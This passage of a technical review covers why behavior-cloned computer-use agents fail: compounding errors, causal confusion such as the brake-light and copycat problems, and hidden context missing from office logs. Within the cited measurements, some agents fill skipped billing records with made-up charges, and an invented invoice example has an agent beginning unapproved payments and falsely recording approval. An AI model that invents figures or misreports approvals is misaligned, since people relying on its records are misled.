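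Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can grow much faster than quadratically. They constructed control problems in which small disturbances die away on their own and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. Even there, the error of any similarly simple imitator can grow at least in proportion to 1.05ᵀ over T steps, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 11 for 50 steps and 17,000 for 200. This happens because the data don't show which of two systems the imitator is controlling, and the corrections that steady one destabilize the other. In a simulation of such a system, the cloned policies eventually did worse than both random inputs and doing nothing.

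The proof covers policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state and add the same kind of random noise everywhere. In the simulations, policies with more flexible randomness did better, and committing to several actions at a time helped further. Simple cloning also avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a later analysis, supports both committing to several actions at a time and widening the range of states in the demonstrations.

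Clicks are closer to discrete actions, like keystrokes, than to continuous ones, like steering. Their coordinates are numbers, but a button is usually dozens of pixels wide and responds the same way wherever it is clicked. A five-pixel error therefore usually has no effect, and an error large enough to matter hits a different target, making it a different action.

Mouse paths are closer to the continuous case. At 30 frames per second, Standard Intelligence's FDM-1 makes 18,000 pointer predictions in a ten-minute task. Rounding the movements into bins doesn't alone prevent errors from compounding, because Simchowitz and colleagues note that the rounding errors can compound too. However, their proof doesn't cover FDM-1, which uses earlier frames and gives each bin its own probability, and a pointer responds to the mouse in a simple way. Pointing at buttons is therefore probably safe. Freehand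 drawing is riskier, since a bad stroke stays on the canvas and the model has to continue from it.

### Measurements on computer-use agents

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from their own errors. The researchers collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long desktop tasks, about two-thirds of which involved more than one application. In each run, annotators identified the decisive error, the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have succeeded. The researchers then restored the computer to its state just after that error, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same agent continue without telling it that anything was wrong.

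| Agent | Runs in which it flagged an error | Recovery just after the error | Recovery 10 steps later | Recovery 20 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38% | 26% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | 29% | 22% | 18% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 28% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 20% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

These rates would be too low to use as r in the earlier arithmetic, because every run starts from an error that the agent had already failed to fix once. The decline with delay is more informative, though the strongest agents failed so rarely that their figures at longer delays come from very few runs. No agent recovered after 25 steps, when the error was no longer in the 20 screenshots that each agent could see. But the published percentages imply that Claude Opus 4.8 had only seven runs at that delay. If its true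 recovery rate were still 18 percent, it would fail all seven about a quarter of the time.

Only 19 percent of the decisive errors were slips of execution, such as a misplaced click. The rest came mostly from misreading the screen, planning badly or stopping at the wrong time, and these errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps. In one task, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real billing records and made up the charges. The invented figures appeared in a saved memo and in a draft post 50 steps later, so correcting the post would have left the memo wrong. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive tasks, describes a similar case in which one planning error led an agent to invent dates and payment amounts. Success on that benchmark also fell sharply as tasks required more applications.

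An agent can check the result of each action before taking the next. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) presents a system that does this. It reports whether each action succeeded and, if so, returns a new screenshot of the window. This should catch a click that missed its target, but it is less likely to catch one that worked but selected the wrong expense category.

Hu and colleagues blame poor recovery on training with clean, successful runs. When they gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B more such runs, its success rate from a normal start rose from 9.2 to 13.8 percent, but its overall recovery rate stayed at 0.35 percent. Training on examples of recovery raised the recovery rate by about ten percentage points. These results are good evidence about that model, but weaker evidence about GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose full training data is not public.

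Agents may be better at undoing errors than at deciding to undo them. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) put agents into deliberately spoiled states and found that they rarely restored an earlier state on their own. Explicit instructions and a picture of the screen to return to raised their success rate more than tenfold. The picture made the test much easier, since they no longer had to work out that something was wrong or how far back to go. In a separate experiment on failed tasks, returning an agent to the step before its error worked better than restarting the task, especially when the agent had only a few attempts.

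### Recoveries in passive logs

Polished demonstrations contain few recoveries, because demonstrators try to avoid mistakes and reviewers may reject recordings that include them. Passive logs record people doing their own work, including when they open the wrong menu and press Escape, or paste into the wrong cell and press Ctrl+Z. These logs therefore probably cover a wider range of screens than polished demonstrations, which should reduce distribution shift. However, nobody seems to have published a count of the recoveries in such logs.

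But these recoveries follow human mistakes, and an agent makes different ones. People hit neighboring keys and forget attachments. An employee who skipped seven billing records would usually know it, and would seldom fill the gap with invented charges, so the log will have few examples of someone finding invented charges in a memo and tracing them back to the billing page.

People also tend to notice a slip as they make it, often before anything on the screen looks wrong. The log then records Ctrl+Z after a screen that looks much like thousands of others where the person kept working. A policy cloned from these examples may learn how often people undo things but not when, and so occasionally undo correct work while leaving its own errors in place.

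Converting the logs into training examples can also remove recoveries from mistakes. If an employee types 47, presses Backspace and types 6, software that merges keystrokes into the final text will record only "46". Keeping the separate keystrokes would preserve the correction, but the agent would also train on typing the 7.

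## Mistaking an action's companions for its causes

A cloned agent can also make mistakes on screens that look just like the ones in its training logs. This happens when it has learned to rely on something that accompanies an action in the data but does not cause it, which researchers call causal confusion. Held-out accuracy is a poor way to detect this problem, and an agent that has it may even score higher than one that doesn't.

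### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the windshield and dashboard, and B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's braking well, but only B drives well. Network A has learned to brake when the light is on, and since the light comes on only after someone brakes, nothing prompts A to start braking when a pedestrian steps out.

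Held-out recordings don't reveal the problem because a person is driving in those too, so the light is still correlated with braking. That correlation fails only when the network itself controls the brake.

De Haan and colleagues draw the situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The state of the world and the driver's action at one moment both affect the state at the next. Some parts of the new state, such as a pedestrian, affect the driver's next action. Others, such as the brake light, don't affect that action but still predict it, because the previous moment influences both the light and the action. For example, a pedestrian who was in the road half a second ago made the driver brake, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is probably still there, which will keep the driver braking. A shared influence like this is called a confounder.

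Standard notation distinguishes predicting an action from causing it. The probability p(a|x) is how often the driver takes action a when x is present in the recordings, and p(a|do(x)) is how often the driver would take it if someone set x by hand. In an invented example, a driver brakes 10 percent of the time, but when the light is on, the driver is still braking a moment later 95 percent of the time. Then p(brake | light on) is 0.95. If a mechanic switched the light on at random moments, the driver would still brake 10 percent of the time, so p(brake | do(light on)) is only 0.10. Cloning fits p(a|x), but an agent that controls the brake needs p(a|do(x)). De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can match the driver's response to every such intervention only if it responds to the same parts of the state as the driver.

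### Experiments with added information

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on MountainCar, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Agents trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations. The cloned policy received the ordinary observation in one version of each task, and in the other it also received the previous action, as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a small digit in the corner of the image.

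Every policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies given only the ordinary observation approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies also given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations but still scored worse when it played.

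These tests are artificial because the researchers planted the misleading clue themselves. For an example closer to real driving, they reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), who cloned two policies in the nearly photorealistic video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, only one of which received a history of the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
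| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The history improved prediction by about 16 percent but cut the distance driven by 46 percent, even though the training data included deliberate disturbances that should have given the policy some practice at recovering. The numbers are a little rough. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so that row probably shows its logarithm or a related loss. The distances have no unit, and the ranges for interventions and collisions overlap. Even so, all three measures of driving got worse with the history.

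A developer might hope to find the misleading inputs by analyzing the log. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The two real causes of the expert's action revealed 0.377 and 0.707 bits about it, and the previous action, which was not a cause, revealed 0.654. The researchers then measured how much each one added for someone who already knew the state and action a moment earlier. All three figures dropped below 0.03 bits, so the test would have concluded that nothing caused the expert's actions. (The true figure for the previous action has to be zero, since it is part of what that person already knows. The measured 0.027 therefore gives an idea of the estimation error.)

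The test failed because each state in MountainCar completely determines the next, so even a real cause adds no information. Office software is often similar, since a menu is usually open because someone has just clicked it. A passive log may therefore not contain enough information to show which parts of the screen a person was responding to. De Haan and colleagues had to intervene to find out, by asking the expert about particular states or by running different policies and comparing their scores.

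### Copycats and stalled cars

In all of these experiments, the misleading clue was the previous action or something that revealed it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame after that. A policy that repeats the last action predicts every frame correctly except the one where the light changes, but it would never set off if it were driving the car.

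Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can work out the previous action from its input. Two consecutive frames usually show whether the car is moving, so the policy doesn't need a list of past actions.

To test for copying, they cloned policies for six simulated robots, giving each policy the last two observations. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from only the nine actions before it. If a cloned policy copies itself more than the expert does, its actions should be easier to predict this way, and they were for all six robots. The prediction error for the cloned policy was about a third of the expert's on a running cheetah and about a fortieth on a humanoid. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn lower rewards, and some of the cheetahs never moved.

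Predictability alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a clone that averaged out random variation in the expert's movements would also be more predictable. The cheetahs that never started are harder to explain by averaging.

Self-driving researchers call this the inertia problem. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, credit its discovery to Codevilla and colleagues (2019), who found that cloned cars often failed to move again after stopping, for instance at a traffic light. A policy that receives the car's speed can learn that a stationary car remains stationary, because that is true of nearly every stationary frame in the recordings. Samsami and colleagues count a run as failed through inertia if the car has almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before time runs out. They add that a developer can reduce inertia by making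 the car accelerate more readily, but that it will then probably hit other cars more often. That change doesn't fix the underlying fault, because the car still isn't using the traffic light to decide when to go.

### Two desktop illustrations

The following two examples are invented. They show how the same faults could arise in office software.

Suppose a log stores an action for every video frame, and in 95 of every 100 frames the action is the same as in the frame before. In most of these frames, the employee is reading or waiting and gives no input. A model that always repeats the last action would predict 95 percent of the log's frames correctly, and about the same share in held-out recordings. But an agent that follows this rule and starts out idle would never do anything.

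A network might learn this rule early because it greatly reduces the training loss. If there are 20 possible actions, guessing at random gives a loss of log 20, or about 3.00 per frame. A policy that gives the last action a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally among the other 19 has a loss of only 0.35. Copying therefore achieves 88 percent of the possible reduction in loss before the network has learned to read anything on the screen.

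An agent that samples from those probabilities would not stay idle forever, because it would change its action every 20 frames on average, or about every two-thirds of a second at 30 frames per second. To an observer, its bursts of activity and pauses would look much like a person working, but the bursts would be unrelated to what was on the screen.

In the second example, a "Submit" button turns blue when the pointer is over it. The button is blue in the frame just before each logged click because the employee has already decided to click it and moved the pointer there. The network learns to click blue buttons. In a rollout, no button is blue until the agent moves the pointer onto one, and if the pointer happens to rest on "Delete", that button turns blue. Like the brake light, the color is an effect of the decision rather than a cause of it.

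Recording the screen without the pointer would not solve this second problem, because the button would still be blue. Taking an earlier frame, as OpenCUA does, should remove both the pointer and the color.

The way a developer converts the log also affects the first example. OpenCUA and NAPsack merge raw events into larger actions, which removes most long runs of identical frames before training. Merged logs still contain some repetition, such as consecutive scrolls or alternating typing and Tab presses, but copying the last action would score far below 95 percent on them. FDM-1, by contrast, keeps all 30 frames per second and receives its own earlier actions, so it meets both of Wen and colleagues' conditions.

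### What more data would do

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that these failures happen but dispute the explanation. They argue that a confounder misleads only when it is hidden, and that in de Haan and colleagues' experiments the policy could observe everything relevant. A network that used only the brake light would go wrong, but network A also receives the view through the windshield. Once it takes the pedestrian into account, the light adds no information, and the probability of braking is the same whether the light came on normally or a mechanic switched it on. A network that fitted enough recordings perfectly would therefore ignore the light.

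On this account, the failures are a form of distribution shift in which feedback plays a large part. A network with limited data, or one too simple to represent the driver's policy, will make some errors, and these tend to occur on frames where the brake light and the road point to different actions. Such frames are rare in the recordings but become common in a rollout, because one mistaken press of the brake turns on the light, which leads the network to brake again.

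Spencer and colleagues also bound how much the shift can add to the agent's loss. Let ε be the error rate on the person's own states, u the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss over the rest of the task, and C the largest ratio, across states, of the agent's visit frequency to the person's. Over T steps, the agent's extra loss is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. Suppose employees spend one frame in 200 on a start page and a stalled agent spends all its time there. Then C is at least 200, and the agent can do badly in the rollout despite a small error rate on the log. If the agent reaches a screen that no employee ever visited, C is infinite and only the T²ε bound applies.

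The two explanations lead to different expectations about collecting more data. If Spencer and colleagues are right, more data should eventually solve the problem, provided that the recordings show everything the person responded to and cover the situations the agent will meet, and that the network is flexible enough to represent the person's policy. The data would include more and more frames where the light and the road point to different actions, and the network could reduce its loss further only by getting those frames right. In the 20-action example, training to reduce the remaining loss of 0.35 would push the network to start using the screen.

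De Haan and colleagues' explanation is less encouraging, because the misleading clue is just as reliable in every new recording. In their own experiments, however, some policies that received the previous action caught up after many more demonstrations, while others did not.

Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak. They report that stronger optimization and different networks gave reasonable results. With 25 expert runs on common control tasks, plain cloning scored the maximum of 500 at balancing a pole and 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. Spencer and colleagues see this mainly as a criticism of the tasks, which they consider too easy to show the failures that engineers meet in real driving.

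*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) includes a small experiment that bears on the disagreement. In a toy version of the brake-light problem, a network receives one input for an obstacle, one for the brake light and three of random noise, and learns from perfect driving. Networks with several layers gradually learned to brake for the obstacle and ignore the light, and deeper ones did so faster. This is what Spencer and colleagues would predict. But a linear network made no progress, which is surprising because the correct rule is linear. It seems that a network can represent the right policy and still not find it in training.

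Spencer and colleagues probably have the stronger theoretical argument, but its conditions are hard for passive logs to meet. They concede that a cloned policy can do badly even with unlimited data if something that influenced the person is missing from the record. When an employee sits idle until the phone rings, nothing on the screen indicates when the employee will act, so the network's best available prediction is still to repeat the last action. It therefore matters a good deal whether office logs include the real cause, because more hours of the same recordings won't supply a missing one.

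### When copying is part of the exact solution

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the shortcut doesn't depend on a shortage of data. Their robot is controlled by a large model that they leave unchanged. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over, and a small second network learns from these takeovers how to correct the large model. The robot then carries out the large model's action plus the correction.

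Let b be the large model's action and h the operator's, so the correction to learn is h − b. If the large model would move the gripper 12 millimeters and the operator moves it 9, the correction is −3. Giving the second network b, the action it has to correct, as an input lets it produce the −b part of the answer by copying b and reversing the sign. The robot's total action is then b + (h − b), which equals h. The large model's contribution cancels out, and the second network has to learn the operator's entire action from the camera images.

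Guo and colleagues prove that this training problem is equivalent to ordinary cloning. The second network is an optimal corrector exactly when b plus its output is an optimal clone of the operator. The short algebraic proof holds for any set of takeovers, so collecting more takeovers never makes the copying less optimal.

They measured the effect in a simulated task of placing a thermal pad on a target. The large model alone succeeded in 57.5 percent of runs. Adding a second network that received b lowered the success rate to 40.0 percent. In many of the failed runs, the gripper hovered over the target and made small back-and-forth movements until time ran out. When the researchers gave the second network only the size of the movement b called for, instead of b itself, success rose to 95.0 percent.

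The theorem doesn't by itself explain why performance fell. Ordinary cloning improves with data, so with enough takeovers the flawed design might still work well, even while copying. Performance fell because a small network had to learn the whole task from a limited number of takeovers, all from situations that the large model had already handled badly. Even so, the flawed design raised the pad's average overlap with the target to 50.9 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for the large model alone. Withholding b makes copying much harder to learn than the correction, but not impossible, because the large model computes b from the same images and a big enough second network could learn to do the same.

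An office equivalent would be a log of employees correcting an AI assistant. If the assistant proposes a pointer position and a second model learns the difference between that position and where the employee clicked, the same algebra applies. It doesn't apply directly to a choice between menu items, because you can't subtract one label, such as "Travel", from another.

### Agents that use a keyboard and mouse

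The closest evidence comes from agents that play computer games with a keyboard and mouse. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, describes an agent trained on a large collection of recorded play in which more than 90 percent of actions were the same as the one before. The developers trained one agent with the usual loss and another with a loss in which each further repeat of an action counts half as much as the last, then tested both on recorded steps and in *Minecraft*.

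| | Usual loss | Repeats count less |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all recorded steps | 59% | 47% |
| Accuracy on steps without repetition | 12% | 39% |
| Success at exploring and handling objects | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| Success in combat | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success in menus and crafting screens | 37.8% | 42.3% |

The agent with the lower overall accuracy did better in all three kinds of task, though the first difference could be due to chance. In menus and crafting screens, the closest of the three to office software, it also needed an average of 164 steps instead of 244. *Game-TARS* attributes the difference to the more accurate agent repeating its previous action too often and getting stuck in loops.

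That explanation is probably partly right, but it doesn't quite fit the agent's score. On recordings where 90 percent of actions are repeats, an agent that only repeated its previous action would score 90 percent, but this one scored 59. Either the test recordings contained much less repetition than the training data, or the agent was doing something more complicated than copying.

The same project had a problem similar to the brake light example. Its recording software logged actions slightly late, so some frames already showed an action's result, and an agent trained on them would learn to recognize actions instead of choosing them. The developers corrected the timestamps by tracking the pointer on the screen and matching its movement to the recorded mouse signals.

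A similar clue appears in public game videos. *NitroGen*, another project on game-playing agents, gets its training labels from videos with an overlay that shows which buttons the player is pressing. The developer has to hide the overlay before training the policy, or the network can learn to copy the buttons from it. Some software tutorials also display the presenter's keystrokes on screen.

A record of its past actions can mislead an agent but still be useful. *Pixels to Play* (2025) reports that an early game agent looked good on recorded data but played badly until the developers hid its past actions. Hiding them caused a problem in the racing game *Need for Speed*, where players shift into gear at some point during the countdown. A player who hasn't shifted yet becomes more likely to do so as the countdown runs, and an agent with no record of its actions can't learn that. An office agent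 without that record would also have trouble knowing whether it had already pressed Ctrl+C.

Yue and colleagues continued that project with more than 8,300 hours of play and gave the agent its past actions again. The agent copied those actions heavily when it was trained on little data and predicted actions without a separate decoding network. More data and the decoder together substantially reduced the copying. With past actions available, the agent held keys down for several frames at a time, as people do, and its play looked more human.

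They then measured how network size and the amount of data affected copying. They replaced some frames in a recording with frames from another scene in the same game, kept the action history the same, and measured how much the agent's predictions changed. A bigger change means the agent relies more on the images. Reliance on the images generally rose with network size, up to 1.2 billion parameters, and with the amount of data, except in the smallest dataset, which had about 30 million frames.

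This is the best evidence so far that more data reduces copying in agents of this kind. It is weaker evidence about other forms of causal confusion, because the test doesn't distinguish between parts of the image. An agent that clicked on whichever button had turned blue would still score well, because it would be relying on the image. The score also kept rising after the networks started to overfit, so heavier reliance on the images did not always come with better predictions.

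FDM-1, which trained on far more video than any of the game projects used, gives some indirect support for this. It receives its earlier actions as input but can still operate interfaces in rollouts, so evidently not every model that can copy its earlier actions ends up relying on copying.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on an agent cloned from office logs. Computer-use agents sometimes repeat an action many times, but this alone doesn't show causal confusion. An agent that keeps scrolling at the bottom of a page may be copying its last action, or it may have failed to detect that the page has stopped moving. If it is built on a language model, it may also be repeating its own earlier text, as language models sometimes do. A researcher could separate the first possibility from the second by changing the action history while keeping the screen the same, and checking whether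 the agent stops scrolling. If it does, the history was causing the scrolling.

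## What the person knew and the log does not show

More recordings can fix causal confusion only if they show what the person was responding to, and office logs often don't. A manager approves an invoice over the phone. A clerk remembers a rule from training two years ago, reads a security code off a second device, or deals with one customer first because a colleague asked. The log records the clicks that follow but not the hidden context, which is the information that led the person to make them.

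### An average over hidden causes

Let u stand for the hidden context and o for the observation. The person chooses an action with probability π(a|o,u), which depends on both. The log contains only o and a, so the best a cloned policy can do is

π(a|o) = Σ p(u|o) π(a|o,u)

The sum runs over the possible values of u, and p(u|o) is how often each value occurs when the screen looks like o. This average minimizes the cloning loss, so a perfect network with unlimited data would still learn it. In the earlier example of the start page with the "New expense" button, u was the visitor's purpose.

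Suppose a company's clerks handle invoices that all look alike on the screen, and a manager has approved half of them by phone. The clerks begin payment on 90 percent of the approved invoices and, through haste or error, on 10 percent of the rest. The cloned policy begins payment on each invoice with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Over 1,000 invoices, the averages are:

| | Clerks | Cloned agent |
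|---|---|---|
| Payments begun with approval | 450 | 250 |
| Payments begun without approval | 50 | 250 |
| Invoices handled correctly | 900 | 500 |

The agent makes five times as many unauthorized payments as the clerks did. But it begins 500 payments in total, the same number as they did, so comparing the totals would not reveal the difference.

Changing how the agent picks an action from the same probabilities doesn't help. If the manager had approved 60 percent of the invoices, the policy would begin payment with probability 0.58, and an agent that always took its most likely action would pay every invoice. If the manager had approved half, any policy without access to the approvals would handle half of the invoices correctly, whatever share it paid.

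### When an agent treats its own action as evidence

The invoice agent can make a second error after the first. Suppose that after beginning a payment, a clerk must enter whether a manager approved it, and the clerks answer truthfully. In the log, 450 of the 500 payments they began had approval, so "Yes" follows "Begin payment" 90 percent of the time.

The agent in effect tosses a coin and begins a payment. If its input includes its recent actions, "Begin payment" is now among them, and the policy answers "Yes" with probability 0.9. The correct probability is still 0.5, because the coin toss had no connection with the manager's phone call. A false "Yes" may also reassure whoever checks the payment next.

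A clerk's decision to begin a payment is evidence that it was approved, because the clerk knew about the approval, but the same action by an agent without that knowledge is not. In the notation used for the brake light, p(approved | begin) is 0.9 and p(approved | do(begin)) is 0.5. The agent's own actions are interventions, so it should not draw conclusions from them about what came before.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues named this kind of error a delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert but not told where the prize is picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize there.

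Later evidence can correct a delusion, but it has to overcome the false evidence first. After an action a and a new observation o′, the two ways of updating are

- counting the action as evidence: p(u | a, o′) ∝ p(u) p(a|u) p(o′|u,a)
- treating it as an intervention: p(u | do(a), o′) ∝ p(u) p(o′|u,a)

They differ only in the factor p(a|u). Suppose the payment software now shows a warning that is three times as likely to appear on an unapproved invoice as on an approved one. If the odds of approval were even before the warning, the correct probability of approval falls to 25 percent. An agent that has counted its own action as evidence of approval starts from odds of nine to one, so the same warning lowers its odds to three to one, or 75 percent.

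In some cases, the false evidence outweighs every failure. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, in which the best lever paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulled the best lever 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If the imitator counts its own pull as evidence that a lever is the best one, the pull multiplies the odds of that lever over any rival by six, while a failure to pay divides them by only three. Those odds therefore double each time the imitator pulls a bad lever and gets nothing.

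They printed three runs of 20 rounds for each way of updating. When the imitator treated its actions as evidence, it settled on the best lever in one run and mostly pulled a wrong one in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of every run. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to language models, whose own text becomes part of their input. Computer-use agents that write out their reasoning have this weakness too. If the reasoning invented during labeling often included sentences such as "The manager has approved this invoice", the agent may write one and then act on it.

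The problem disappears if the screen already shows whether the manager approved the invoice, because the agent's action then adds no information. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues propose that an expert say, at each step of the agent's own run, what the expert would have done. A fixed log can't provide this. If the agent begins a payment that the clerk in the recording did not, the rest of that recording no longer applies. The developer could switch to a recording in which a clerk did begin payment, but that invoice had probably been approved. A bigger log has the same problem. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open question.

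Reinforcement learning, which now usually follows cloning, can correct a delusion if the score depends on the hidden fact. But scoring only the final screenshot probably won't help, because a false "Yes" on a form looks the same as a true one.

### When imitation works anyway

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that hidden causes are generally present whenever the expert could observe something the imitator cannot. Many do no harm. For example, a clerk might use the menu when one hand is on the mouse and a keyboard shortcut otherwise. The log doesn't show where the clerk's hands were, so the clone will mix the two methods at random, but it will do the work just as well.

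Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, a paper first presented in 2020, worked out exactly where the line falls for a single decision. Their test starts from a causal diagram like the one for the brake light, with the hidden causes included:

1. Erase the arrows that leave the action, so that the action no longer affects the outcome.
2. Look for a set of recorded inputs that, once known, leaves no remaining statistical link between the action and the outcome.
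3. If there is such a set, clone the action from those inputs alone. The policy will then produce the same distribution of outcomes as the expert.

If there is no such set, the diagram can't guarantee that any policy will succeed. The position of the clerk's hands passes this test because it affects how the clerk opens a form and nothing else that matters. The phone call fails because it affects both whether the clerk begins payment and whether payment is right, and no recorded input accounts for it.

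Zhang and colleagues give the example of drone footage of a highway, which shows the cars' positions and speeds. The driver also responds to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see. In a toy version with two possible actions, the driver always chooses correctly. A clone that perfectly matches how often the driver takes each action on the recorded inputs is right half the time.

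The test can also rule out inputs that a developer might want to include. In another version of the highway example, the hidden tail light mattered only through its effect on the driver, so cloning from the front car's speed was enough. The footage also showed a neighboring car, whose braking depended on both the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the outcome. The gap between the clone's outcome probabilities and the driver's was 0.002 when the clone ignored the neighboring car and 0.29 when it used everything in view. So giving a policy the whole screen is not always safe, even when everything on it is accurate.

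Imitation can still work in some cases that fail the test if the log records a quantity through which the action has all of its effect on the outcome. The developer then looks for a policy that reproduces the recorded distribution of that quantity. Zhang and colleagues did this successfully in a small experiment with images of digits. The method can't work for the invoices, because the clerks handle 90 percent correctly and no policy without access to the approvals can do better than 50 percent.

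*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extended the condition to several actions in a row. Its example of a hidden cause is a car horn, which a driver hears but an image dataset does not record. Checking the full condition becomes impractical for tasks of a thousand steps, so *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) replaced it with an approximation that uses only a short window of recent steps.

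They tested this on simulated robots walking through mazes. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, while the imitator had only a compass that a hidden wind disturbed. Methods that used every input, including the compass, almost never reached the goal. Plain cloning without the compass reached 89 percent of the expert's success rate for a four-legged robot in a medium maze, but 71 percent in a large maze and 31 percent for a humanoid. Choosing the right inputs removed the confounding, but small errors still built up over long tasks. Two methods that added practice in the maze averaged about 90 percent of the expert's success rate.

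These results show that hidden causes can be overcome, but the winning methods had practice in the environment and a correct causal diagram, neither of which a passive log provides. Tagor and colleagues had the diagram because they had put the hidden causes into the mazes themselves. No such diagram exists for an office, and drawing one would require knowing about the phone calls, which the log doesn't show.

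### Context that comes to light later

Sometimes evidence of the hidden context appears later in the task. The clerk's manager might confirm the phone approval by email an hour later. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the context stays the same throughout a run and later observations gradually reveal it.

An imitator can provably match the expert's average performance eventually if the observations identify the context, early mistakes can be corrected, and the imitator learns from its own runs, either by practicing in the environment or by having the expert correct it. Cloning from recordings has no such guarantee. It may fail even when a successful policy is available, because the clone treats its own early actions as if the expert had taken them.

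In their version of the five-lever game, the imitator received noisy feedback after every pull, enough in principle to find the right lever. Yet in one setting, the cloned policy picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in only about one run in five after 2,000 steps. These policies calculated their probabilities exactly from the true rules of the game, so neither a shortage of data nor a weak network could have caused the failure, even though it looks like the copycat problem.

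Small changes in how noisy the expert or the feedback was could determine whether cloning succeeded. Surprisingly, cloning worked over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. This fits the lever arithmetic, because a careless expert's choice is weaker evidence of which lever is best, so an imitator that wrongly treats its own choice as such evidence is misled less.

Swamy and colleagues also trained a simulated cheetah to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, but the imitator was told only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history should have helped it work out the target, but it performed worse on average. A policy that received the expert's corrections on its own runs showed no such sharp decline.

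The second requirement may matter most for the invoices. If the confirming email never arrives, the agent can cancel a pending payment, provided it gives the missing email more weight than its own earlier click. If it works out the context only after the bank has sent the money, it can no longer cancel the payment.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers learning from fixed recordings and separates hidden causes the expert knew about from those the expert didn't. In its example, an airline's analysts set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the dataset lacks. The recorded ticket prices also move with operating costs, which the analysts didn't know when they set the margins. A good imitator should try to infer what the analysts knew about seasons and events, and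 ignore the cost fluctuations as noise.

A policy that uses the history h can at best output the average of the expert's intended action given h, which is the earlier formula with h in place of the current screen. Cloning learns this average plus a second term, the part of the noise that can be predicted from h. This second term is a bias that more data of the same kind won't remove.

Shao and colleagues remove the effect of this noise with a method from econometrics. They assume that the noise simply adds to the expert's action, and that noise more than k steps old is unrelated to the current noise. History from at least k steps back can then help predict the current situation without carrying any information about the current noise. Their algorithm uses that older history to separate what the analysts intended from the effect of the costs.

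In a simulation of the airline, cloning did little better than a random policy, with or without the history. The new method came closest to the expert, especially when the noise lasted only one step. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the method had almost no advantage over one that ignored the analysts' private knowledge, because history that old revealed little about the current season.

This improves on the 2021 work because it needs neither practice nor an expert to consult. But its assumptions suit prices better than clicks, and Shao and colleagues say that k generally can't be verified from data. Their error bound also includes a term for context the history doesn't reveal, and a phone call that leaves no trace falls entirely into that term.

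### Demonstrating the search for information

A developer who controls data collection can take a more direct approach and have the demonstrator look for the missing information while being recorded. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team tested this on a real two-armed robot in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (November 2026). Someone placed a block outside the robot's initial field of view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer arm and put it in place.

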